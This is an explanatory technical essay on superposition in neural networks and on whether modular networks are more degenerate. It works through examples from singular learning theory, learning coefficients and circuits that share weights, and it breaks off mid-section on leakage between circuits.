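# Superposition and the argument that modular neural networks are more degenerate

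## What do superposition, modules and degeneracy mean?

A trained neural network is in superposition when it represents more features of its input than its layers have dimensions, by giving the features overlapping directions. It is degenerate to the extent that many different settings of its parameters produce the same behaviour. Both properties hinder mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out from a network's internals how it computes its outputs. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) argues that networks made of weakly interacting modules are likely to be more degenerate, and that learning therefore tends to favour them. Superposition is a problem for this argument because circuits that share neurons interact.

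### Neurons, features, circuits and modules

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, that computes its output through a series of layers. In the notation of Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, a layer takes a list of numbers x and returns σ(Wx + b), where W is a matrix of weights, b is a list of offsets called biases, and σ is a fixed non-linear function that acts on each number separately. A common choice for σ is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Each entry of a layer's output is a neuron, and its value on a given input is its activation. A layer with n neurons therefore has an n-dimensional activation space, in which each input corresponds to one point. Training adjusts the parameters to lower the loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are. The usual method is gradient descent,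 which repeatedly moves the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest.

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French". Having one neuron per feature would be convenient, and some neurons in image classifiers come close to this, such as those that respond to curves. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) reported in *Toy Models of Superposition* that such neurons seem to be rare in large language models. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several things with no obvious connection. Researchers therefore usually look for a feature as a direction in activation space. If feature 1 has direction W₁ and strength x₁, and so on, the activation is the sum x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …, and a neuron is just one of many possible directions.

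Researchers have not settled on a definition of a feature. Elhage and colleagues defined it as any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, and admitted that this was slightly circular. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) ask for evidence that the network uses the feature. Activity along the feature's direction should predict the concept, and changing that activity should change the network's behaviour accordingly. They also note cases in which a single direction describes a concept poorly, so treating features as directions is a good approximation with known exceptions.

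A circuit is a set of weights and features that together carry out one identifiable computation. The standard example in language models is a pair of attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) that together continue a pattern that appeared earlier. A module is a part of a network whose variables interact strongly with each other and weakly or not at all with the rest. A circuit is defined by what it computes, whereas a module is defined by its isolation from the rest of the network. Two small networks with only zero weights between them are two modules, and each may well be a circuit too. If the same two computations ran through one shared set of neurons, there would still be two circuits, but the neurons would no longer divide into two modules.

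### Five features in two dimensions

The standard picture of superposition comes from a small network that Elhage and colleagues trained. Its input is five numbers, one per feature, each of which is zero with some fixed probability and otherwise lies between 0 and 1. The network compresses the five numbers into two, h = Wx, and then approximates the original five as ReLU(Wᵀh + b), using the transpose of the same matrix. The loss is the squared error, with more weight on features that the experimenters designated as important.

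The outcome depends on sparsity, the condition that only a few features are active on any one input. When all the features are usually active, training gives the two most important features a dimension each and drops the other three. When each feature is zero 80% of the time, the model represents four features in two pairs, and the features in each pair point in opposite directions. At 90%, it represents all five, with directions that run from the centre of a regular pentagon to its corners.

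Five directions in a plane cannot all be at right angles to each other, so reading one feature also picks up some of the others. This is interference, the error that one feature or circuit causes in another because they share neurons or directions. Neighbouring corners of the pentagon are 72° apart and overlap by cos 72° ≈ 0.31, while the others are 144° apart and overlap by about −0.81. The readings below are for arrows of length one, before the bias and the ReLU are applied.

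| Active features (each at strength 1) | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Feature 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 only | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.31 | 1.31 | −0.50 | −1.62 | −0.50 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

In the top row, the ReLU removes the negative readings, and a bias of about −0.31 removes the two small positive ones. The bias also shrinks the correct reading, which longer arrows can partly compensate for. The middle row is the case Levine draws. Both active features read 1.31 instead of 1, which is wrong but usable. The code fails in the bottom row, where feature 2 is absent but gives the strongest reading, because the arrows for features 1 and 3 add up to an arrow that points in exactly the same direction as the arrow for feature 2.

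Sparsity keeps such failures rare. If each of the five features is active on 10% of inputs, independently of the others, then 59% of inputs have no active feature, 33% have exactly one, and 8% have two or more. The pentagon can cause failures on that 8%, but it lets the network represent three extra features on the rest.

The ReLU matters as much as the sparsity, and an even smaller example in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows what it contributes. Take two features that are each either 0 or 1, active independently with probability p, and store them in a single number, h = f₁ − f₂. ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h) recover both features unless both are active, in which case h is zero and both are read as zero. The total expected squared error is therefore 2p². Storing one feature perfectly and always guessing zero for the other gives an expected squared error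 of p, so storing both has the lower error whenever p is below one half. Without the ReLU, a linear reading of h never explains more than half the variance of either feature, however rare the two become.

Two-dimensional examples also make superposition look more cramped than it is in practice, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension of the space. Levine connects this to compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering a sparse signal from few measurements. If at most s of m features are active at once, on the order of s·log(m/s) dimensions are enough to recover them exactly, given random directions and a suitable decoding procedure. That procedure solves an optimisation problem, which is more than one layer of a network does, so the next layer may not be able to recover the features easily even when the stored numbers determine them.

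Polysemantic neurons on their own are weak evidence of superposition. Shi and colleagues give a counterexample in which two features are represented on two neurons and rotated by 45°. Both neurons respond to both features, but the feature directions are still at right angles, so the features don't interfere. Their definition therefore requires that the feature directions overlap and that one decoder can still recover each feature to a stated accuracy. Researchers can check both requirements in toy networks because they chose the features. Nobody has a list of the true features in large language models, and Barez and colleagues still consider superposition in those models a hypothesis. They add that the usual methods for extracting features can find interpretable ones even where there is no superposition.

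### Storing and computing

The pentagon network reproduces its inputs, which requires only storage, or representation in superposition. A working network must also compute new features. Suppose a layer stores "the text is in French" and "the text is a recipe" as two overlapping directions. Whether both are true is a new, non-linear function of the two features, so some neurons have to compute it while other features interfere with their inputs.

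Computation in superposition means computing more non-linear functions than a layer has neurons, on inputs where few of the functions are needed at once. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, use about the simplest possible test case, in which one layer of 50 ReLU neurons must output the ReLU of each of 100 sparse inputs. Using one neuron per function would leave out half the functions, so a network that does reasonably well on all 100 must use each neuron for several functions. The functions then share the weights that compute them as well as the space that holds the results, and this is the kind of sharing that matters for modularity.

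### Degeneracy and the volume of good parameters

Networks have many free directions, which are ways of changing the parameters without changing the network's behaviour. For example, doubling the weights and bias going into a ReLU neuron and halving the weights coming out leaves the network's function the same. In an attention head, two of the weight matrices affect the output only through their product, so any change that preserves the product doesn't affect the output. If all the weights coming out of a neuron are zero, the weights going in can take any value.

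Counting free directions works only when every direction is either completely free or clearly not, and real loss functions have intermediate cases. Singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed, measures volume instead. Shift the loss L so that its minimum is zero, and let V(ε) be the volume of the region of parameter space where L is below ε. The learning coefficient is

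λ = lim (ε → 0) of ε · d log V(ε) / dε.

λ is the slope of log V plotted against log ε. If V(ε) = k·ε^a for constants k and a, then log V = log k + a·log ε, its derivative is a/ε, and multiplying by ε gives λ = a. A low λ means high degeneracy, because the volume shrinks slowly as the permitted loss shrinks, so many settings near the solution do almost equally well. Restricting the volume to the neighbourhood of one solution gives the local learning coefficient, which is the version researchers estimate for trained networks.

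Suppose a model has two parameters, each between −1 and 1, and its loss is L = w₁². The loss is below ε when w₁ lies between −√ε and √ε, whatever the value of w₂. This region is a strip of area 2√ε × 2 = 4√ε, so λ = 1/2. If the loss is instead L = w₁² + w₂², both parameters matter, and the region is a disc of area πε, so λ = 1. Reducing ε by a factor of 100 shrinks the disc's area by a factor of 100, but the strip's area by only a factor of 10.

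In general, N parameters that each contribute a squared term give λ = N/2. So 2λ is the number of parameters that matter, which is one for the strip and two for the disc. Bushnaq and colleagues adapt 2λ to trained networks and call it the effective parameter count. It can be fractional. For L = w⁴, the good region is the interval from −ε^¼ to ε^¼, so λ = 1/4 and the single parameter counts as half a parameter. A method that counted zero second derivatives would treat the parameter as free, because the second derivative of w⁴ is zero at its minimum. Carroll's introduction to the theory, *DSLT 1. The RLCT Measures the Effective Dimension of Neural Networks*, uses cases like this to show why volume is the better measure.

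Levine works through a loss that depends on a product of parameters, L = a²b², which is zero whenever either parameter is zero. The good region is a cross along the two axes with area of order √ε·log(1/ε), and λ is 1/2, so the two parameters count as one. A weight into a neuron and a weight out of it multiply in the same way.

### Looking at a finite resolution

In the limit ε → 0, a parameter counts in full even if its effect is far too small to matter. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore drop the limit and define λ(ε) = ε · d log V(ε)/dε at a chosen loss resolution ε. Two parameter settings count as equivalent if their losses differ by less than ε. Their example has one parameter, w, and the loss L = c²w² + w⁴, where c is a small positive number.

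The two terms are equal when c²w² = w⁴, that is at |w| = c, where each of them is c⁴. The changeover therefore lies near ε = c⁴. (The 2024 paper prints c^¼, a misprint.) Well above c⁴ the quartic term dominates, V(ε) ≈ 2ε^¼, and λ(ε) ≈ 1/4. Well below it the quadratic term dominates, V(ε) ≈ 2√ε/c, and λ(ε) ≈ 1/2. Solving the quadratic equation for w² gives the whole curve:

λ(ε) = ¼ · (1 + 1/√(1 + 4ε/c⁴)).

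With c = 0.1 the changeover is near ε = 0.0001, and the numbers run as follows.

| Loss resolution ε | Volume V(ε) | λ(ε) | Effective parameter count 2λ(ε) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.62 | 0.26 | 0.52 |
| 0.0001 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.72 |
| 0.000001 | 0.020 | 0.50 | 0.99 |

The same parameter counts as half a parameter at coarse resolution and as a whole one at fine resolution. This matters for superposition because interference produces many small effects, and whether they count depends on ε. Nobody has a general rule for choosing ε. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest choosing it to suit the question, for instance by setting it to the typical difference between networks trained on the same task from different random starting points.

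The volume carries information that λ leaves out. At the finest resolution in the table, the interval is ten times as wide as it would be for L = w², although λ is almost the same in both cases. Bushnaq (2025), in *From SLT to AIT*, interprets volume as description length. The number of bits needed to specify the solution closely enough is the base-2 logarithm of the total volume divided by the volume of good settings. On the square from −1 to 1, at ε = 0.000001, the strip takes about 10 bits, none of them for the free parameter w₂, and the disc takes about 20. λ gives only the rate at which the number of bits grows as the tolerance tightens.

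The choice of loss needs care as well. Two networks can make different mistakes and still have the same average loss on the training task, so a volume computed from that loss may lump different functions together. Training also usually stops short of a minimum, where the definition of λ does not strictly apply. Bushnaq and colleagues deal with both problems by means of a behavioural loss, which compares a network with parameters θ to the original network with parameters θ*:

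L_B(θ) = the average, over the training inputs x, of ‖f_θ(x) − f_θ*(x)‖².

Here f_θ(x) is the network's output. The behavioural loss is zero at θ* by construction, so θ* is always a minimum, and the loss is zero elsewhere only where the outputs match those at θ* on every training input. Matching outputs is stricter than matching average performance, so the learning coefficient of the behavioural loss is at least as high as that of the training loss. In their full definition, the effective parameter count is 2λ(ε) for this behavioural loss.

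### Why learning might favour low λ

A Bayesian learner spreads probability over all parameter settings and reweights them by how well they fit n data points. It gives the neighbourhood of a solution a weight of roughly e^(−F), where F ≈ nL + λ log n is the free energy and L is the loss per data point. If two solutions have equal loss, the one with the lower λ gets more weight, by a factor of n raised to the difference in λ. For a million data points and a difference of 1/2, that factor is 1,000.

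Applying this to gradient descent, which follows one path through parameter space without averaging, is an assumption. Levine describes it as a central open question, but two papers give it some support. *Almost Bayesian* (Hennick and De Baerdemacker, 2025) models the late stage of training as diffusion through a porous material, and concludes that gradient descent settles into a Bayesian distribution modified to account for which regions the path can reach. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (Larsson, 2026) studies gradient descent with added random noise, and finds a pull towards more degenerate solutions that becomes very strong close to them. However, Larsson derives the limiting motion without proving that the process converges to it, and the result requires a smoother loss than ReLU networks have.

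## Why would modular networks be more degenerate?

If training favours degenerate solutions, it should also favour any structure that leaves more of a network's parameters free to vary. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that modularity does this. Each module has its own free directions, and if two modules are disconnected, moving along a free direction in one cannot disturb those in the other. Connections between modules can allow such disturbance, so a connected network may have fewer free directions than its modules would have separately.

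### Free directions that interact

Two free directions interact if moving along one affects whether the other is still free. In a model with three parameters and the loss L = w₁², w₂ and w₃ can take any combination of values without changing the loss. The solutions form a plane, and the model has two degrees of freedom that do not interact.

The loss L = w₁²w₂², which is zero on a cross, is the opposite case. At the centre of the cross, either parameter can change while the other stays at zero, so there seem to be two free directions. But once w₁ has moved, any change in w₂ raises the loss. The two parameters count as one, so the two directions together provide only one degree of freedom.

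At a finite loss resolution, the centre of the cross does add some volume. With both parameters between −1 and 1 and ε = 10⁻⁴, the loss is below ε on 5.6% of the square, compared with 1% for the loss w₁² and 100% for a loss that depends on neither parameter. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) gives the general formula:

−log V(ε) = λ log(1/ε) − (m − 1) log log(1/ε) + a bounded term.

The multiplicity m is 2 for the cross and 1 for the loss w₁². The term containing m grows so slowly that λ dominates at fine resolutions.

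*Bayesian Generalization Error of Poisson Mixture and Simplex Vandermonde Matrix Type Singularity* (Sato and Watanabe, 2019) lists two exact rules for combining losses that depend on separate parameters. The λ of their product is the smaller of their two λs, and the λ of their sum is the sum of their λs. The product rule gives λ = 1/2 for the cross, and it also covers intermediate cases such as L = w₁⁴w₂⁴, where λ is 1/4. That is half an effective parameter, so the two free directions provide one and a half degrees of freedom. The sum rule applies to disconnected modules.

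### Two modules with no connection

Bushnaq and colleagues consider a network with two modules, M₁ and M₂. M₁ turns one part of the input into one part of the output, and M₂ does the same for the rest. Each parameter is either inside M₁, inside M₂, or a cross-module weight. If the modules are disconnected, the cross-module weights are all zero. As long as they stay at zero, the behavioural loss is a loss for M₁ plus a loss for M₂, so the two modules' learning coefficients add, and so do their degrees of freedom.

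A network with four weights and no ReLUs is enough to show this. M₁ multiplies its input x₁ by a to get a hidden value v, and then multiplies v by b to get its output. M₂ multiplies its input x₂ by c and then by d. All four weights are 1 in the trained network, and the inputs are independent, with mean zero and mean square 1. The behavioural loss is

L = (ab − 1)² + (cd − 1)².

Each module has one free direction, because doubling a and halving b leaves ab unchanged, and the same goes for c and d. Neither change depends on the other module's weights. The network therefore has two effective parameters and two free directions.

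### Adding a connection

Adding w·v to the output of M₂, where w is the strength of the link, makes the hidden value v a mediating variable, which is a value inside M₁ that influences M₂. Doubling a and halving b still has no effect on the output of M₁, but it doubles v, which changes the output of M₂.

To count the free directions that survive, Bushnaq and colleagues define a constrained loss for M₁. It adds a penalty for any change in the mediating variables v₁, …, v_m:

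L_C(θ₁) = L₁(θ₁) + Σᵢ [the average over x of (vᵢ(θ₁, x) − vᵢ(θ₁*, x))²].

Here L₁ is the original loss for M₁, θ₁ is M₁'s parameters, and θ₁* is their trained values. Moving along a direction that is free under L_C leaves every mediating variable unchanged on every training input, so it cannot interfere with M₂. If the cross-module weights are fixed, the whole network's effective parameter count is the count for L_C plus the count for M₂. L_C is never smaller than L₁, so its learning coefficient is at least as high. With a link of strength 1, the example has L_C = (ab − 1)² + (a − 1)², which is zero only when a = b = 1. M₁ therefore loses its free direction, and the network has three effective parameters instead of two.

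In a larger network, keeping a single mediating variable unchanged on every input can remove more than one degree of freedom, since it may determine several of the weights that produce the variable. Directions that don't affect the mediating variables remain free in any case. By this argument, networks should therefore be more degenerate when their modules have many internal free directions and interact through few variables. If the modules influence each other, M₂ also needs its own constrained loss.

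### Weak links

The constrained loss treats every link as equally strong, but a very weak link should hardly count. If v changes by Δ, the output of M₂ changes by wΔ, which adds w²Δ² to the behavioural loss. This stays below ε only if Δ is smaller than √ε/w. A link of strength w therefore constrains v only as tightly as a link of strength 1 would at the coarser resolution ε/w².

Let γ̃ be the number of degrees of freedom that a link of strength 1 removes. Such a link reduces the volume of good parameter settings by a factor of about ε^(γ̃/2), so a link of strength w reduces it by a factor of about (ε/w²)^(γ̃/2). Setting this equal to ε^(γ/2) and solving for γ gives the cost of the link:

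γ = (1 − 2 log w / log ε) · γ̃.

The cost is γ̃ for a link of strength 1, falls to zero at w = √ε, and stays zero for weaker links. The table gives costs as multiples of γ̃.

| Link strength w | Permitted change in v at ε = 10⁻⁴ | Cost at ε = 10⁻⁴ | Cost at ε = 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 0.03 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.49 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 |

If several links impose independent constraints, the fractions of the volume they leave multiply. Suppose each link would leave the same fraction at full strength. At ε = 10⁻⁴, two links of strength 0.1 each leave a tenth of the original volume, so together they leave a hundredth, the same as one link of strength 1. Bushnaq and colleagues regard this as a rough first approximation, because the constraints in a real network are rarely independent. For example, two mediating variables that always change together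 amount to a single constraint.

A link of strength w reduces a network's degeneracy by an amount proportional to log(w/√ε). Bushnaq and colleagues therefore suggest looking for modules by dividing a network so that the sum of these logarithms, over all links between the parts, is as small as possible. Many weak links can add more to this sum than one strong link. At ε = 10⁻⁴, ten links of strength 0.02 add one and a half times as much as one link of strength 1, although the squares of their strengths add up to only 0.004. This could matter a good deal for circuits that share neurons, if they affect each other in many small ways.

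Bushnaq and colleagues derive the formula as a change in the learning coefficient by writing the link strength w as a power of ε, so the link gets weaker as the resolution gets finer. In a trained network, however, w is fixed, and λ(ε) goes from its value without a link to its value with a full link as ε falls past w². By that measure, a link of strength 0.1 already counts almost in full at ε = 10⁻⁴.

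The graded penalty does correctly describe the logarithm of the volume, which *From SLT to AIT* interprets as description length. If γ̃ is 1, a link of strength 1 adds about 6.6 bits to the description at this resolution, and a link of strength 0.1 adds about 3.3. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* sets the tolerance in proportion to 1/n for n data points, so ε = 10⁻⁴ corresponds very roughly to n = 10,000. With that much data, a Bayesian learner would give the network with the 0.1 link about a tenth of the weight of the unlinked network, if the two were otherwise equally good and equally degenerate.

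### The weights that the argument holds fixed

That last condition may well fail, because the cross-module weights are parameters too. Bushnaq and colleagues fix them at their trained values and acknowledge that they haven't worked out what happens when these weights also vary. So they claim only that modular networks tend to have fewer effective parameters "all else equal". They accept that the most degenerate low-loss solutions to real tasks may not be modular, although they know of no compelling reason to expect this.

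In the small example, letting w vary removes the advantage of modularity completely. If w* is the trained value of w, the behavioural loss becomes

L = (ab − 1)² + (cd − 1)² + (wa − w*)².

The free direction that the link had blocked is available again, because doubling a while halving both b and w leaves both outputs unchanged. The disconnected network has gained an effective parameter, because w now has to be zero.

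| Trained network | Effective parameters with w fixed | Effective parameters with w free to vary |
|---|---|---|
| No link (w* = 0) | 2 of 4 | 3 of 5 |
| Link of strength 1 (w* = 1) | 3 of 4 | 3 of 5 |

Ignoring any limits on the range of w, the two networks in the right-hand column have the same volume of good settings at every resolution, because changing w* shifts the permitted values of w without changing how many there are.

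A single linear layer with four inputs and four outputs gives the same result. Let y = Wx, where the inputs are again independent with mean zero and mean square 1. If each weight Wᵢⱼ changes by Δᵢⱼ, then output i changes by the sum of Δᵢⱼxⱼ over the four inputs. The mean square of that change is the sum of Δᵢⱼ², because the products of different inputs average to zero. The behavioural loss is therefore a sum of 16 squares, one per weight, which doesn't depend on the trained weights. So λ is 8 and the layer has 16 effective parameters, whatever W is.

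Suppose W is block-diagonal, with two modules that each have two inputs and two outputs. Eight of its sixteen weights lie inside the modules and the other eight are zero. All sixteen count as effective parameters, as in a dense matrix, because a weight that has to be zero is exactly as constrained as one that has to be 0.7. The count falls to eight only if the architecture leaves out the connections between modules, and then training can't affect whether the network is modular.

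Hidden layers do not change this as long as the network stays linear. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) gives a theorem by Miki Aoyagi that the learning coefficient of a linear network depends only on its layer widths and the rank of the overall map. For y = W₂W₁x with four hidden units, 32 weights and an overall map of rank four, the theorem again gives λ = 8, so there are 16 effective parameters and 16 degrees of freedom. The freedom comes from mixing the hidden units, since replacing W₁ with GW₁ and W₂ with W₂G⁻¹ leaves the output unchanged for any invertible matrix G.

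If the overall map is block-diagonal, the hidden layer can keep the two modules apart or mix them, and the local learning coefficient is the same either way. The theorem gives the lowest λ among the optimal settings, but here every optimal setting has the same λ because a suitable choice of G turns any one into any other. Fully separated solutions form an 8-dimensional subset of a 16-dimensional set of equally good solutions, so a learner that chose from the whole set by volume alone would almost always end up with mixed hidden units.

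### Where free directions come from

ReLUs restrict this kind of mixing, so linear networks are not a complete test. *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory* (2025) shows that learning coefficients for ReLU units are equivalent to those for linear units once the input space is divided into suitable regions. The coefficients then depend on which neurons are active in which regions. These activation patterns are one of three sources of degeneracy that Bushnaq and colleagues identify, and none of the three requires modules.

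The first source is linear dependence between the activations in a layer. Suppose the fourth input of the four-by-four layer always equals the sum of the first two. For each output, raising the weight on the fourth input and lowering each of the weights on the first two by the same amount leaves the output unchanged. That gives one free direction per output, so the effective parameter count falls from 16 to 12. If the first two inputs belong to one module and the fourth to the other, all four free directions involve cross-module weights, so an analysis that fixed those weights would miss them.

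Exact dependence is unlikely in a trained network, but approximate dependence has a similar effect. If the activations along some direction have a root mean square of s, the weights that act on that direction can change by about √ε/s before the loss rises by ε. For example, if ε = 10⁻⁴ and s = 0.01, those weights can change by about 1.

Gradients can also be linearly dependent. If later layers use only the sum of outputs 3 and 4, then for each input, raising the weight to output 3 and lowering the weight to output 4 by the same amount leaves the loss unchanged. This again gives four free directions. In non-linear networks the number of free directions is less certain, because dependent gradients guarantee only that the second derivative of the loss is zero along those directions. Higher-order terms can still make the loss rise, as they do for w⁴.

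The third source is synchronised neurons, which are ReLU neurons that are active on exactly the same training inputs. Because they switch on and off together, they can be mixed with positive coefficients and the next layer can undo the mixing. If the weights into the layer have full rank, a group of k synchronised neurons provides k² free directions. Eight neurons that all have different activation patterns have only eight free directions, because each ReLU neuron can be rescaled. Two synchronised groups of four have 32, and a single group of eight has 64. Similarly, two attention heads with the same attention pattern on all the training data have 2d² extra free directions, where d is the dimension of a head. Some of these directions can also be counted under the first source, because dependent activations allow some of the same changes.

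Synchronisation does not clearly favour separate modules. Two modules that process independent inputs will usually be active at different times, so their neurons cannot form one large synchronised group. Two groups of four have half as many free directions as one group of eight, but they can compute more, because the group of eight has only one pattern of switching on and off. A fair comparison would hold the task fixed and count the separate activation patterns it needs. A modular solution would be more degenerate if it used fewer of these patterns, or fewer independent activations and gradients, than the alternatives.

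Bushnaq and colleagues also prove that, for every effective parameter a network saves through dependent activations or synchronised neurons, the network can be rewritten so that at least one pair of variables in adjacent layers does not interact. For instance, when the fourth input is the sum of the first two, one can add its weights to theirs and set its own four weights to zero. These zeros make the interactions sparser, but they may be scattered so that every part of the network is still connected to every other. The interaction basis, a change of coordinates built on these ideas, separated modules in small networks, but *The Local Interaction Basis* reports finding no modules in language models.

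### Evidence from trained networks

Later measurements give some idea of how free directions are arranged in practice. In *Functional Degeneracy in Neural Networks*, Matveev, Esser and colleagues (2026) trained small "student" networks of different widths to imitate a fixed "teacher" network. They used the behavioural loss to rank directions in parameter space by their effect on the outputs, then counted how many of the top directions they needed to recover a given level of performance. Each extra neuron brought 21 parameters, but added about 10.8 directions to this count while the student was narrower than the teacher, and only about 1.7 once it was at least as wide.

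So most of the extra parameters were redundant, but the redundancy was hard to locate. When Matveev and colleagues tried to shrink the networks by removing individual weights or whole neurons, the number of parameters they had to keep still grew with width. They conclude that the redundancy is spread over combinations of parameters. The argument for modularity assigns each free direction to a single module. These results don't directly support that assignment, but they don't rule it out, since a module can contain many neurons and the study did not compare modular networks with non-modular ones. On a standard task of recognising handwritten digits, the number of directions kept growing roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, so the levelling-off may not be general.

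Finding modules in trained networks would not show that modular solutions have a lower λ, because other explanations for modules don't require this. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) reports modular organisation in language models and suggests that it arises because learning one computation disrupts another when their neurons are mixed. *Pre-carved Niches* (2026) finds that, before learning begins, the architecture and input statistics largely determine how a language model divides up its tasks, and that early training then amplifies this division.

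## What happens to that argument when circuits share neurons?

Bushnaq and colleagues begin by assigning every activation direction in the network to one of two modules. When circuits share neurons, such an assignment may not exist, in which case the next step, adding up each module's free directions, no longer applies as it stands. Sharing doesn't necessarily make a network less degenerate, though, because two circuits can share all their weights and keep as many free directions as two separate modules if they don't interfere with each other.

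This objection does not seem to have appeared in print in this form. Bushnaq and colleagues come closest when they remark that their method for choosing directions might need an overcomplete basis (more directions than dimensions), which could connect their framework to superposition. In *Circuits in Superposition* (2024), Bushnaq and Mendel address superposition directly and mention ideas for using singular learning theory to study whether training favours sparse circuits, but they don't return to the modularity argument. The worked numbers that follow are therefore illustrations, not published results.

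### More circuits than dimensions

A layer with D neurons has D independent directions in any basis. If T circuits each need d directions, and Td is greater than D, those directions can't all be independent. In the pentagon network, five features use two dimensions. If each feature belonged to a different circuit, at most two of the five circuits could have a direction to themselves.

Circuits can share directions without sharing weights. Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025), in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, point out that each weight in the pentagon network is relevant to only one feature's circuit. They think real networks are very unlikely to work this way, because it would limit how many circuits fit into a given number of parameters. They therefore define circuit superposition separately, as circuits sharing parameters or, more generally,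 corresponding to directions in parameter space that are not at right angles. To study it, they trained a variant of the pentagon network to output linear combinations of its inputs instead of copies.

*Circuits in Superposition 2*, by Linsefors and Bushnaq (2025), shows what such sharing looks like in a wide network. Each weight matrix after the first layer is a sum over circuits:

W = E₁w₁U₁ + E₂w₂U₂ + … + E_T w_T U_T.

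Here U_t reads circuit t's values from the neurons of one layer, w_t is the circuit's small weight matrix, and E_t writes the results to the neurons of the next layer. The weight between two neurons is the sum of the contributions from every circuit that uses both, so it doesn't belong to any one module, and changing it can affect all of those circuits.

### Constraints add, free directions intersect

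A change to a shared weight is free only if it is free for every circuit that uses the weight. Take an output neuron with three weights a, b and c and no ReLU, and suppose that it only ever receives two kinds of input. On the input (1, 1, 0) the output is a + b, and on (0, 1, 1) it is b + c. These are two very small circuits that share the weight b. If both inputs are equally common, the behavioural loss is

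L = ½(Δa + Δb)² + ½(Δb + Δc)²,

where Δa, Δb and Δc are the changes in the weights. The first circuit alone has two free directions: c can change on its own, and a can rise while b falls by the same amount. The second circuit also has two. The neuron can't have four free directions, because it has only three weights. In fact it has one, which is to raise a and c and lower b by the same amount.

The constraints, meaning combinations of weights that have to stay fixed, add up across circuits. Each circuit imposes one constraint, and two constraints on three weights leave one free direction. Two separate circuits with three weights between them would also have one free direction.

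The same count works for larger circuits if one keeps only the squared terms in the loss. Suppose two circuits share 100 weights, and each imposes 30 independent constraints. Each circuit alone would leave a 70-dimensional space of free changes. These two spaces must overlap in at least 70 + 70 − 100 = 40 dimensions, so the network has at least 40 free directions. Two separate modules with 50 weights and 30 constraints each would have 20 + 20 = 40, so under this approximation sharing does not reduce the number of free directions. In general, N weights with r₁, r₂, …, r_T constraints from T circuits leave at least N − (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T) free directions, whether or not the circuits share weights.

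Sharing neurons leaves more free directions if the circuits have some constraints in common. If both circuits need the same ten combinations of weights to stay fixed, the total falls from 60 constraints to 50, and the network has 50 free directions. *Circuits in Superposition 2* notes that circuits that do similar things can reuse machinery in this way, though their errors may then add up systematically instead of averaging out.

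The comparison also favors the separate modules, because it ignores the weights between them. A dense layer connecting ten neurons to ten others has 100 weights. Splitting both sets in half leaves only 25 weights inside each module, too few for 30 independent constraints. The other 50 weights run between the modules and have to stay at zero.

Chrisman and colleagues use the fact that a direction can be free for one circuit but not for another. They expect a network to have extra free directions on any subset of its training data, and their method looks for parameter changes that strongly affect some inputs and barely affect others. In the pentagon network, it found one such change per feature. Each change mainly altered the outputs on inputs where its feature was active, but it also had a small effect on inputs that interfered with that feature.

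*Superposition Without Compression*, a short blog note, uses the volume argument to reach the opposite conclusion. It claims that entangled solutions fill most of the low-loss region even when a network has room to keep its features apart, so superposition may be the default. A commenter objected that the note equates superposition with polysemantic neurons. The objection is fair because mixed solutions also fill most of the low-loss region in linear networks, where they don't represent any extra features.

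### What sharing can cost

The count of 40 assumes that each circuit's outputs depend only on the weights the circuit needs. Leakage breaks this assumption because, when circuit A is active and circuit B is not, part of A's signal can pass through B's weights and affect the output, so B's weights also matter on A's inputs. The largest errors in *Circuits in Superposition 2* arise this way. Turning a circuit off sets its activations to zero but leaves its weights in place, so signals from active circuits leak into inactive ones and return as noise in the next layer. Changing this noise raises the behavioural loss, unless the effect is too small to detect at the chosen loss resolution.

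To see how quickly leakage could use up the free directions, suppose each circuit's leakage through each of the other circuits adds five independent constraints.

| Circuits using 100 weights | Constraints | Free directions |
|---|---|---|
| Two separate modules of 50 weights | 30 + 30 = 60 | 40 |
| Two circuits that share weights, no leakage | 60 | 40 |
| Two circuits that share weights, with leakage | 60 + 2 × 5 = 70 | 30 |
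| Three circuits that share weights, no leakage | 90 | 10 |
| Three circuits that share weights, with leakage | 90 + 6 × 5 = 120 | 0 |

The circuits' own constraints grow in proportion to the number of circuits, but the constraints from leakage grow with the number of pairs of circuits. In the last row, no free directions remain, and the 120 constraints can't all be independent because there are only 100 weights.

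Even without leakage, the number of weights limits how many circuits can fit. Four circuits with 30 constraints each would impose 120 conditions on 100 weights, which in general have no exact solution. *Circuits in Superposition* likewise says that the network it constructs can't carry out more distinct operations than it has parameters, because each operation takes some number of bits to specify. Separate modules face this limit too, but in a dense layer they run out of neurons long before they reach it.

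Leakage depends on the number of neurons as well as the number of weights. *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters* (2025) describes a method that spreads a fixed number of weights over more neurons, which reduces interference and improves performance. So a network can have less leakage without having more weights to constrain.

### Keeping inactive circuits silent

Whether leakage imposes a full constraint depends on whether it gets through the next ReLU. Elhage and colleagues split their loss by the number of active features. In the part with a single active feature, negative readings add nothing to the loss.

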